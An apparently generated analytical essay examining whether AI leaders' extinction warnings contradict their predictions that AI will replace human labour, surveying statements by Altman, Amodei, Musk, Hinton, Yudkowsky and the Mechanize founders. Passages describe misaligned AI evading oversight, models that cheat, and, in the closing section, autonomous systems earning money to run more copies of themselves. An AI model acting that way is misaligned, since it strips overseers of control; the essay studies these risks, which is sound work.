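# Do warnings of AI extinction contradict promises that AI will replace human labour?

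## The two claims and five ways they might conflict

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who study its dangers have made two claims about its future. One is that AI could cause human extinction, and the other is that AI will come to do most of the work people are now paid to do. Some individuals and companies make both claims, and critics have called the combination incoherent, hypocritical or a way of selling the product. Defenders reply that both claims follow from the same premise about how capable AI will become.

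In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compares the AI industry's message to a pitch from a door-to-door salesman for the Cursed Microwave company. The microwave cooks any food perfectly, but it also irradiates everyone in the house, leaving them paralysed and unable ever to work again. The salesman expects society to respond with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, so the family can live on welfare. He adds that the company sees a 2 to 25 percent chance that its microwaves will destroy the human race. Smith would turn the salesman away and call the FBI, yet he thinks the pitch only modestly exaggerates what OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, tell the public. The 2 and 25 percent figures come from their chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction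 at about 2 percent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has spoken of a 25 percent chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly, which is a broader category than extinction.

The salesman's claims are consistent, since an oven could be strong enough to disable its owner and also carry some chance of killing everybody. The listener is alarmed because the salesman believes what he is saying and keeps selling anyway, or doesn't believe it and has a hidden motive, or thinks a paralysed household on welfare is a selling point. Those are different complaints, and evidence for one can be evidence against another. Smith thinks the companies' fears are sincere. He finds the extinction half of the pitch less foolish than the half about work, because a company can at least add that its own version is safer and ask for regulation.

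### The claims in writing

The standard text of the extinction claim is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that “mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority” and rank the risk with “pandemics and nuclear war”. They include Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

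The sentence is much weaker than a prediction of extinction. It contains no probability, no date, no account of how AI would kill anyone and no call to stop building AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it in good conscience.

For the labour claim, critics usually cite the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. Read strictly, this definition covers only what AGI would be able to do. A system may outperform a person at a job and still not replace them, because it costs more, lacks a licence or serves customers who want a human being. OpenAI also called the timeline uncertain. But it said it would “attempt to directly build” AGI, which means trying to make machines that employers would have reason to prefer to people for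 most jobs. In the same charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions, and committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

OpenAI's later texts depart from the charter's wording. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the economic definition and wrote of “universal prosperity”, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new document as concerned less with the future and more with the present. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI argues that people matter more as AI improves, because somebody has to set direction and decide what is worth doing. This is hard to reconcile with the charter if “most economically valuable work” includes setting direction, but easier if people end up doing a small part of the work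 and that part becomes more important.

Anthropic addressed both claims in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. Of the 335 pages, 93 deal with risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company acknowledged that advanced AI systems could pose “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”, an existential risk being one of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The filing also valued the work of knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in the previous year, as Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* reported. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making these workers “meaningfully more productive” and did not say it would take over their work. The AI commentator Zvi complained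 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

### Terms and movements

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, while the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems “generally smarter than humans”. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects several more definitions, including Peter Voss's, which covers the thinking of a well-educated person and explicitly excludes physical abilities. They share the idea of AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The choice matters to the argument. AGI is able to replace most labour by definition under the charter's wording, but under Voss's a plumber's job could survive AGI until robots were built to do the physical work.

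Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and it need not be malicious to do so. Much of the fear of extinction concerns misaligned systems that are more capable than the people trying to correct them. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes misalignment as models acting without human authorisation, coordinating with one another or evading oversight.

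Three overlapping communities did much to spread these ideas. The Rationalists formed around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning, and many of them decided early that AI would matter more than almost anything else. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, took shape around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord in Oxford in 2011. It concentrated at first on global poverty but has since become a large source of money for AI safety. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a critical position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, cites a figure of $336 million in safety research funding from Open Philanthropy, which has roots in the movement.

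Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Its critics tend to define it more strongly. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, describe it as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. The argument for this stronger version multiplies a probability by a number of lives. If the future could hold N lives, then cutting the probability of extinction by p is worth p × N lives on average. Globaia repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could host 10⁵⁸ digital people. With that figure as N, a reduction of one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements about unprecedented events, not observed frequencies.

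People can fear extinction by AI without counting the lives of future generations, because the death of everyone now living would be reason enough. The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk include a congressman, climate scientists and pandemic specialists, and their signatures alone don't show that they are longtermists.

### Forecast, promise and aim

"AI will replace human labour" can express three attitudes. A forecast is a belief that it will happen. A promise adds that it will be good, and good for somebody in particular. An aim is an intention to make it happen. People can hold any of these without the others.

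Tao Lin, who works on AI safeguards at Anthropic, has made a clear case of the bare forecast, with no promise attached. Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reported a November 2026 interview in which he said that nearly everyone on earth would become permanently unemployable and have to live on government welfare. He expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in almost every field around the end of 2027, with mass unemployment following much later, once firms had adopted the systems and built robots. He wanted AI research to slow to a quarter of its present pace and thought people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* likewise reported Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs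 as a worry.

Altman's “universal prosperity” is a promise about living standards and does not explicitly mention the end of work. The charter's commitment to build AGI is an aim. Whether something counts as a promise can also depend on who is listening. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, argues that AI companies make their real promise to investors: employers will dismiss workers, keep half their salaries and give the other half to the AI company. Employees hear this as a threat, but on Doctorow's account the talk of job losses is itself the pitch to investors.

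People who warn of extinction are saying that it could happen unless somebody acts, usually because they want to prevent it. So those accused of contradicting themselves are often saying that extinction, which they oppose, is possible, and that the replacement of human labour, which they may or may not welcome, is probable. This is far from saying that the same thing both will and will not happen.

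### The five accusations

Critics who call the two forecasts incoherent argue that they exclude each other, because if AI kills everyone, nobody is left to lose a job or to employ the AI. But there is a strict contradiction only if the same person is sure of both outcomes over the same period, or gives them probabilities that add up to more than one. Someone might give a 70 percent chance to a future in which AI does most work and humanity survives, and a 10 percent chance to extinction. Those beliefs are consistent even though the outcomes exclude each other, because the probabilities add up to only 80 percent. Smith's salesman, who puts the chance of extinction at 2 to 25 percent, leaves a 75 to 98 percent chance that his customers survive.

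In a more serious version, the conflict is between the forecasts' assumptions. Employers will hand over their work only to AI that does what they ask, but extinction through misalignment requires AI that disobeys. To establish a contradiction, a critic would have to show that obedience in ordinary employment rules out disobedience later, in other systems or when the stakes are higher.

Critics who call the forecasts exaggerated can accept that they are compatible, but object that both depend on a machine nobody has built. Müller and Spielkamp argue that believers in salvation and catastrophe both take the arrival of AGI for granted, when it is a speculative assumption. Globaia, summarising work by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, writes that paradise and doom “assume the same machine-god”. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from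 Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the choice between apocalypse and redemption because it distracts from data centres and AI weapons.

Whether this accusation is right depends on facts about AI, not on the speakers' character. For it to hold, AI would have to stall well short of doing most jobs, either permanently or for long enough to make it pointless to discuss either outcome now. On the day the 2023 statement appeared, Sara Goudarzi (2023) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that large language models make frequent errors because they predict text from patterns, without understanding. The errors of 2023 are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. In November 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year before, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh.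 Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). But faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show that AI will be able to do most jobs.

The charge of exaggeration also holds only if both claims depend on the same level of capability, and they may not. A model that helped a small group design a new pathogen could contribute to a global catastrophe even if it couldn't do most people's work. Gulf News describes a scenario from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which people plan and carry out such an attack.

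Other critics focus on what the speakers do. Goudarzi asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much, since people can stop making AI in a way they cannot stop a tsunami. Salon (2024) made the same criticism of the Rationalists and effective altruists, some of whom had helped found, fund and staff the companies whose race they said was heading for extinction. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applies it to the companies, which warn of danger and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that in its prospectus Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outrun safety.

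Critics tend to conflate the conclusion that the speakers can't really believe the warning, which makes their conduct evidence of insincerity, with the conclusion that they do believe it and are behaving recklessly. To establish recklessness, a critic has to show that someone who believed the warning and cared about other people would not act this way. That means addressing the reasons such a person would give, chiefly that a less careful developer would otherwise build the same thing, or that the benefits are worth the risk. OpenAI's pledge to stand aside for a careful rival helps the critic because anyone can compare the company's conduct with a standard it set for itself. A typical trigger suggested in the charter is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

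People's conduct is weaker evidence that they disbelieve the extinction warnings than it seems. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, buyers pushed them 17 percent above the offer price. The Business Times called this both perverse and sensible. Investors make money if the fears are overblown, and the money would not have mattered if the fears are correct. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely therefore has nearly the same reason to buy as someone who thinks it absurd. This excuse is weaker for the people who build the systems, because their work may change the odds of extinction, while a single share purchase hardly does.

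Critics have also called the warnings insincere since the statement came out in May 2023. That same day, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), in the Los Angeles Times, asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and the linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, accused “AI bros” of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft and energy use. In the autumn of 2026, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Michael Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), made versions of the argument that the warnings are marketing.

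The accusation holds only if the speaker doesn't believe the warning or claims more confidence than he has. A profitable warning can still be honest, and Serazio's argument that extinction warnings can double as a pitch does not require anyone to be lying. A warning can also distract people from present harms whether or not the speaker believes it. Amodei has told CBS News that his concerns are genuine, but he would say this even if they were not. Better evidence would be a difference between what someone says in private and in public, or a pattern of giving warnings when they help the business and stopping when they don't.

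The last accusation is that people who claim to protect humanity want to make human beings unnecessary. A forecast can't support this accusation, because predicting an outcome doesn't imply wanting it. Tao Lin expects nearly everyone to become unemployable but wants the process to slow down, so the accusation doesn't apply to him, whatever one thinks of his employer. Critics need evidence of an aim, and the charter's definition of AGI is the obvious evidence to cite.

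Even then the argument is missing a step, because people can be unnecessary as workers without being unnecessary altogether. Retired people and small children do no paid work, and societies that look after them do not regard them as surplus. Someone might want to end the need for paid labour so that people are free to do other things, and Altman's talk of individual fulfilment suggests this motive. A critic could supply the missing step by showing that the speakers care more about something else, such as digital successors, than about existing people. Or the critic could drop the claim of a wicked aim and argue that the plan itself is dangerous, because people who lose their economic role will also lose their influence and protection, whatever anybody intended.

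### Which accusations can stand together

| Accusation | What must be true of AI | What must be true of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Nothing in particular | Believes two forecasts that cannot both hold |
| Exaggeration | It stays far short of doing most work | Nothing: may be honest or not |
| Reckless conduct | Nothing in particular | Believes the warning and builds or funds AI without sufficient reason |
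| Insincerity | Nothing in particular | Does not believe the warning as stated |
| Making people unnecessary | Nothing in particular | Wants AI to displace people, at their expense |

The accusations conflict in the right-hand column. An insincere warner does not believe that AI threatens extinction, so that belief cannot contradict what he believes about jobs. His statements might contradict each other, but that would be a flaw in his sales talk rather than his thinking. Nor can he be reckless in the sense at issue, since he sees no great danger in what he is building. A critic who shows that Amodei or Altman never meant the warnings has therefore shown that he deceived the public, but has also ruled out the charge that he took what he himself considered a gamble with human lives.

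Exaggeration is just as hard to reconcile with incoherence, because two forecasts drawn from the same inflated estimate of AI agree with each other. Exaggeration does not excuse bad conduct, however. A man who sells what he believes is poison does wrong even if the packet contains chalk. Similarly, the aim of making people unnecessary would be no better if the technology could not achieve it.

Townhall's reply to Tao Lin mixes these charges together. It suggests that dystopia helps to sell the product and may win the large companies regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. It also suggests that the gloom is a fantasy that has long had a hold on Silicon Valley, and adds that no earlier technology ended human employment for good. The historical point would count against Lin's forecast whatever his motives. The other two suggestions can't both describe the same person, because someone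 in the grip of a fantasy believes in the danger and so isn't inventing it to make a sale.

Two combinations are consistent. In the first, the developers know that AI is less powerful than they claim, and they exaggerate both the danger and the savings on wages because both attract money. In the second, they believe both claims, build the systems anyway, and are content for most people to end up with nothing to contribute. The developers believe opposite things in these two accounts, so a critic of "the industry" can hold both only by applying them to different people.

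## Who warns, who promises, and who does both

When one person fears that AI will cause extinction and another plans to automate offices with it, the two disagree, but neither has contradicted their own view. To show a contradiction, a critic therefore has to establish who said what and when, because several of the best-known speakers have changed their stated views.

### Warners who want AI stopped or slowed

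The starkest warning comes from Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and his colleague Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. They argue that developers can't predict an AI's goals from the way they trained it, and that those goals will almost certainly differ from ours. In their view, once an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Engineers would have to solve this problem before testing the solution on an AI capable of killing them, because they wouldn't survive a failed test. In *Time* magazine in 2023, as Salon recounted, Yudkowsky called for countries to shut down the computer farms that train the most powerful systems, and to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban. Neither man sells the technology he warns about.

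Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, have also warned about AI's effect on work. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. He told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and higher profits.

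Bengio signed an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They also asked whether society should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation, treating both as dangers. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI.

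Both men did much of the research behind today's systems, most of it before they held their present views. A critic could say that they helped to create the danger, but changing their minds was not a contradiction.

### Amodei's two warnings

At an Axios conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), meaning the probability he assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He gave a 25 percent chance of things going “really, really badly” and a 75 percent chance of things going really, really well. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the bad outcomes to include threats to social systems and serious misuse of AI, as well as existential risks. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent.

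The same year, he warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 20 percent. By May 2026 he was talking more about productivity, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*.

Amodei has made both claims, though half of entry-level office jobs is far from all human work. His two estimates fit together awkwardly. At the conference he divided the future into outcomes that go very badly and outcomes that go "really, really well", with nothing in between. Unemployment of 20 percent, not far below the American peak in the Great Depression, has to fall into one group or the other. Either "really, really well" can include a great deal of hardship, or his warning about jobs is partly the same warning as his 25 percent. It would be unfair to read too much into a quick answer on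 a conference stage, but a p(doom) is not very informative until the speaker explains what counts as doom.

Amodei runs one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, and he defends this largely by arguing that less careful people would otherwise lead the field.

### Altman, from 2015 to 2026

Critics quote Altman more than anyone, and his position is the hardest to establish. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted in February 2015, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine would not need to hate people and might take the resources they live on while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He did not mention jobs. He wrote the post before he and others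 founded OpenAI, as the person who reposted it in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts* pointed out, so he had no OpenAI product to advertise.

A few months later, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which is the remark critics like best. Torres, in Salon, quotes him as saying that AI would “most likely sort of” end the world, while Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, leaves out the “sort of”. Either version sounds like a joke. The blog post is better evidence of what he believed, because he gave his reasons there.

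Altman made both claims together most clearly in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They expected superintelligence to be more powerful than earlier technologies in both its benefits and its dangers. Later that month Altman signed the statement on extinction, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. Futurism mocked him for signing, since he was probably doing more than anyone alive to bring advanced AI into existence. That criticism concerns his conduct rather than the consistency of his claims, because he, Brockman and Sutskever based both the hope and the fear on the same estimate of what AI will be able to do.

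He later became more optimistic. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct and that we were heading towards the best world ever. Somebody who puts the risk at 2 percent can say this honestly, but it is very different from calling AI "the greatest threat". *The Intelligence Age*, his essay of September 2024, does not mention extinction. The only drawback he specified was labour-market disruption, and he expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think.

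Altman then became more pessimistic about jobs before becoming more optimistic again. In 2025 he told Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, that some areas of the labour market could be “totally, totally gone”, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. In May 2026 he told a bank conference in Sydney that he was delighted to have been wrong about entry-level office jobs and no longer expected a “jobs apocalypse”. He had let an AI answer his messages, found that he cared about dealing with people himself, and gone back to answering some of them. TechCentral's *Sam Altman plays down AI 'jobs apocalypse' fears* noted that he cited no employment figures. The next month he told CNBC that, among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI most were also hiring most.

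Hiring by growing companies is thin evidence for a revised forecast. These companies hire people and also buy new technology, so their hiring doesn't show how the technology affects employment. Altman's better reason was that models were still bad at supervising long and complex tasks, but that reason will no longer apply if they improve.

In August 2026 Altman complained on David Senra's podcast that people who build AI had talked for years about extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits well. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) noted that in other appearances he had still forecast that whole categories of jobs would disappear. In September he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. He also thought the safety concerns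 made it a bad time for OpenAI to go public.

Over eleven years, Altman has strengthened and softened his two claims independently of each other. A critic who pairs his 2015 remark with his remark to Bowman is combining statements made ten years apart, and Altman said much to the contrary in between. The claim that he has been inconsistent over time is easier to support, but he could have honestly changed his mind or said what suited the moment.

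### Musk, and the builders who aren't afraid

Elon Musk has called AGI the "biggest existential threat" and put his p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that a point would come when no job was needed. Earlier that year he too had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months after that he announced a new AI company, xAI. Musk made both claims within a year, while it takes some searching to find a month in which Altman made both.

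Other technology executives reject the extinction claim. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and chose “more hysterical”. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped, and in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save us than destroy us. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave.

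Their views on labour vary. Huang has said that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, rather than to AI itself. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on a dole, and he contrasted his own plans with theirs. Amazon is among the companies that have announced that AI is replacing some of their jobs. Because they all reject the extinction warning, they would not contradict themselves by promising that AI will replace human labour.

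| Speaker | Extinction | Labour | Builds or funds AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods | Not part of their case | No, they want a ban |
| Hinton | 10–20% within thirty years (2024) | Mass unemployment (2025) | Formerly, at Google |
| Bengio | Signed the 2023 statement | Signed a letter that lists the automation of all jobs among the dangers (2023) | Non-profit research on safer AI |
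| Amodei | 25% that things go very badly, which is broader than extinction (2025) | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years (2025) | Runs Anthropic |
| Altman | Greatest threat (2015); signed the statement, then said we won't all go extinct (2023); no gamble acceptable (2026) | Some areas “totally gone” (2025); no jobs apocalypse (2026) | Runs OpenAI |
| Musk | 10–20% | No job will be needed (2023) | Co-founded OpenAI, founded xAI |
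| Huang | Dismisses it (2023) | People who use AI will take the jobs of those who don't | Nvidia sells the chips |
| Zuckerberg | “More hysterical” (2016) | Rejects the aim of automating all valuable work (2025) | Meta trains models |
| Bezos | Overhyped (2018) | No comparable forecast; Amazon says AI is replacing some jobs | Amazon invests in Anthropic |

Only Amodei, Altman and Musk warn that AI could cause human extinction, say it will replace human labour, and run companies that build it. Hinton makes the same two claims but no longer builds AI.

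### Did the people who feared AGI start the race?

Torres makes a larger accusation in Salon, arguing that no group has done more to accelerate the race to AGI than the “doomers”. The term is an informal and often hostile label for people who expect an AI catastrophe. Torres's evidence is a history of who introduced, inspired and paid whom, and some of the links are stronger than others.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, when they were looking for money to start DeepMind. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked him to invest, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Cade Metz also reports in *Genius Makers* (2021), his history of the field, that the founders reached Thiel through the summit. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind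 get funding, but Altman had no part in DeepMind, and Torres concedes that Altman was partly teasing.

The account of the meeting is therefore well supported. Torres also suggests that DeepMind might never have started without the summit, “or at least not when it did”, but this is a guess. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI and might have found another investor. Torres does not present Thiel as someone who feared extinction, so Thiel's investment is weak evidence of how people who did fear it behaved.

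Yudkowsky changed his mind. In 2001 he created a mailing list whose topics included strategies to accelerate the Singularity, a hypothetical moment when AI begins to redesign itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. By 2023 he wanted governments to use force to prevent something very similar. He may well regret having made AGI attractive to ambitious people, but he expressed his enthusiasm and his alarm in different decades.

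The links through Jaan Tallinn, who has both warned about AGI and invested in AI companies, are firmer. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, has called AGI by far the biggest risk facing humanity this century. He invested in DeepMind in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which he also co-founded, has described him in its biography as a former investor director of the company. According to Torres, he put $25 million into Anthropic in 2021 and led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Anthropic also named him as the lead investor when it announced the round.

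Altman's blog post shows that he feared superhuman AI in the year he helped start OpenAI, and Musk had similar fears. Altman, who took part in the decision to start the company, later wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in it. The *New York Times* concluded in 2023 that Yudkowsky and his writings had played key roles in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and many of its early recruits were effective altruists.

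So people who feared AGI did help to start or fund three of the leading companies, but it is much less certain that there would have been no race without them. By the time Torres wrote, OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon, 160 times Tallinn's $25 million. Early money matters out of proportion to its size, since it keeps a company open long enough to attract larger investors. But researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had commercial reasons to pursue AI regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote.

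We also can't infer motive from the payments and introductions. Tallinn could have invested to make money, to get a say in the companies or to learn early what they were doing. Torres suggests that many doomers thought somebody would build AGI anyway and trusted themselves to do it most safely. If that is right, they may have been arrogant and mistaken, but they meant what they said about the danger.

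### Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, the researchers Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that their new company would enable “the full automation of the economy”. Critics of other companies usually have to infer such an aim. In 2022, Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and forecasts AI progress. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Ege Erdil also worked there and that Matthew Barnett had recently left.

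Mechanize's founders planned to supply simulated workplaces where AI developers could train their frontier models, rather than build one of their own. The training would use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task so that it succeeds more often. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* described an imitation desktop with email, a web browser, coding tools and Slack channels, where an AI agent attempts a piece of work and tries again if it fails. The founders wanted to cover what models did badly in 2025, such as long tasks with no clear test of success, work that depends on other people, and changes of plan when something goes wrong. They started with office work, because manual work would also need robots.

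They called the potential market "absurdly large", writing that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The figures make their aim clear, but no seller of automation could collect the full amount. An employer will switch only if the machine costs less than the wages, and competing sellers would push its price down towards the cost of running it.

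Mechanize's founders promised abundance and much higher living standards. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform. That might happen while automation is partial, but no such roles would remain if Mechanize achieved its stated aim. He also said that if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. That helps people who own property or live under a government willing to support them. The closest thing to a contradiction in this episode is between full automation and rising wages, and it doesn't involve extinction.

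The announcement on the company's website lists the investors as Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. *Startup Seeks To Replace All Human Labor With AI* (Gánem, 2025) also lists Jeff Dean, a senior AI scientist at Google.

The angriest reaction came from people worried about AI risk. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor on X. Effective altruists argued about it online for days. Some thought that donors had funded Epoch's research in the hope of making AI safer, and that Mechanize's founders were now using what they had learned there to speed AI up. Others replied that Barnett had argued openly against slowing AI for years, so he could hardly have betrayed that cause. Barnett said that he had never diverted money given for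 slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate funding and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks or data. One critic noted that the word "meaningful" still allowed some use. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, stayed in his post but said that he too had grown more sceptical of AI risk and wanted the people close to him to benefit from AI soon.

In November 2025 the founders set out their own view of extinction in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argued that nothing in the behaviour of existing models pointed to alien motives, and that models that cheat or produce antisemitic abuse are copying recognisably human vices. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have predicted. The founders answered that training gives much closer control,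 because it adjusts every connection in a network directly, while evolution could act only through the genome. They also expected AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which it would be powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, and developers could find and fix faults during those stages.

Two months later, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) called the probability of extinction directly caused by AI "very low" and doubted that delaying AI would reduce it much. But in a later reply to a reader, he wrote that general-purpose AI agents are risky precisely because they are useful.

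The founders' best argument is the one from intermediate stages, which depends on faults appearing while the AI is still weak enough to correct. Good behaviour in a chatbot that couldn't seize power is limited evidence about a system that could. But even if the founders are wrong, they don't contradict themselves, because they promise that AI will replace human labour and reject the prediction of doom. Critics can still accuse them of exaggerating what AI will do, or of wanting to make workers unnecessary.

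### One movement, two factions

In the Mechanize affair, the warning and the promise came from opposing sides. Elmore warned that AI will kill everyone, while Barnett, who still calls himself an effective altruist, wants it to do all the work. The two came to public attention because Elmore's side was denouncing Barnett's company. Someone who followed the affair from a distance could have missed this quarrel and concluded that effective altruists hold both views at once.

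Critics of the AI industry mistake disagreement for contradiction when they combine Amodei's fears with Huang's confidence, and critics of "Silicon Valley" do the same with an even larger group. A group contradicts itself only if it adopts both positions, as a parliament would if it passed one bill to raise a tax and another to abolish it.

Movements give out money, jobs and esteem, and critics can fairly hold them to account for these. But it matters who made each decision and what they knew at the time. Epoch received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and sought donations and staff through the movement. That money paid for research and forecasts that people on both sides of the argument used. Nobody has produced evidence that it paid for Mechanize. The movement's funders may have been careless about where their grantees would go next, but they did not knowingly fund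 both a campaign against AI and a company to accelerate it.

The case is stronger with Anthropic. Much of its early money came from rich technology executives with ties to effective altruism, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both men had also given large sums to the movement's projects. Organisations that warned of extinction therefore depended on people who were also funding one of the companies in the AI race, and members of the movement went to work for that company. They had little excuse for not knowing about these ties, since Anthropic had announced who led its funding round.

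Even this charge is about conduct, and the donors may have had a good enough reason for it. The charge applies to them and to organisations that honoured them or took their money while knowing where else they put it, but not to a Rationalist who has spent the same years calling for Anthropic to be closed.

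## Whether both predictions can be true

Amodei, Altman and Musk have each made both claims, so critics can fairly ask them whether both could be true. Defenders usually deny the conflict and also argue that taking one forecast seriously is a reason to take the other seriously, because a machine that could do people's work would have much of what it needed to take power from them.

### The abilities both forecasts need

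Suppose a company wants AI to replace its head of purchasing rather than help her. The system will have to plan months ahead, notice when a supplier fails to deliver and find another way to get the goods. It will have to send messages, sign contracts, move money and bargain with suppliers who want higher prices. It will also have to do most of this unsupervised, because if someone must check every step, the company still needs a person in the job. If the same system can do thousands of other jobs, copies of it can earn money, which can pay for the computing power to run more copies.

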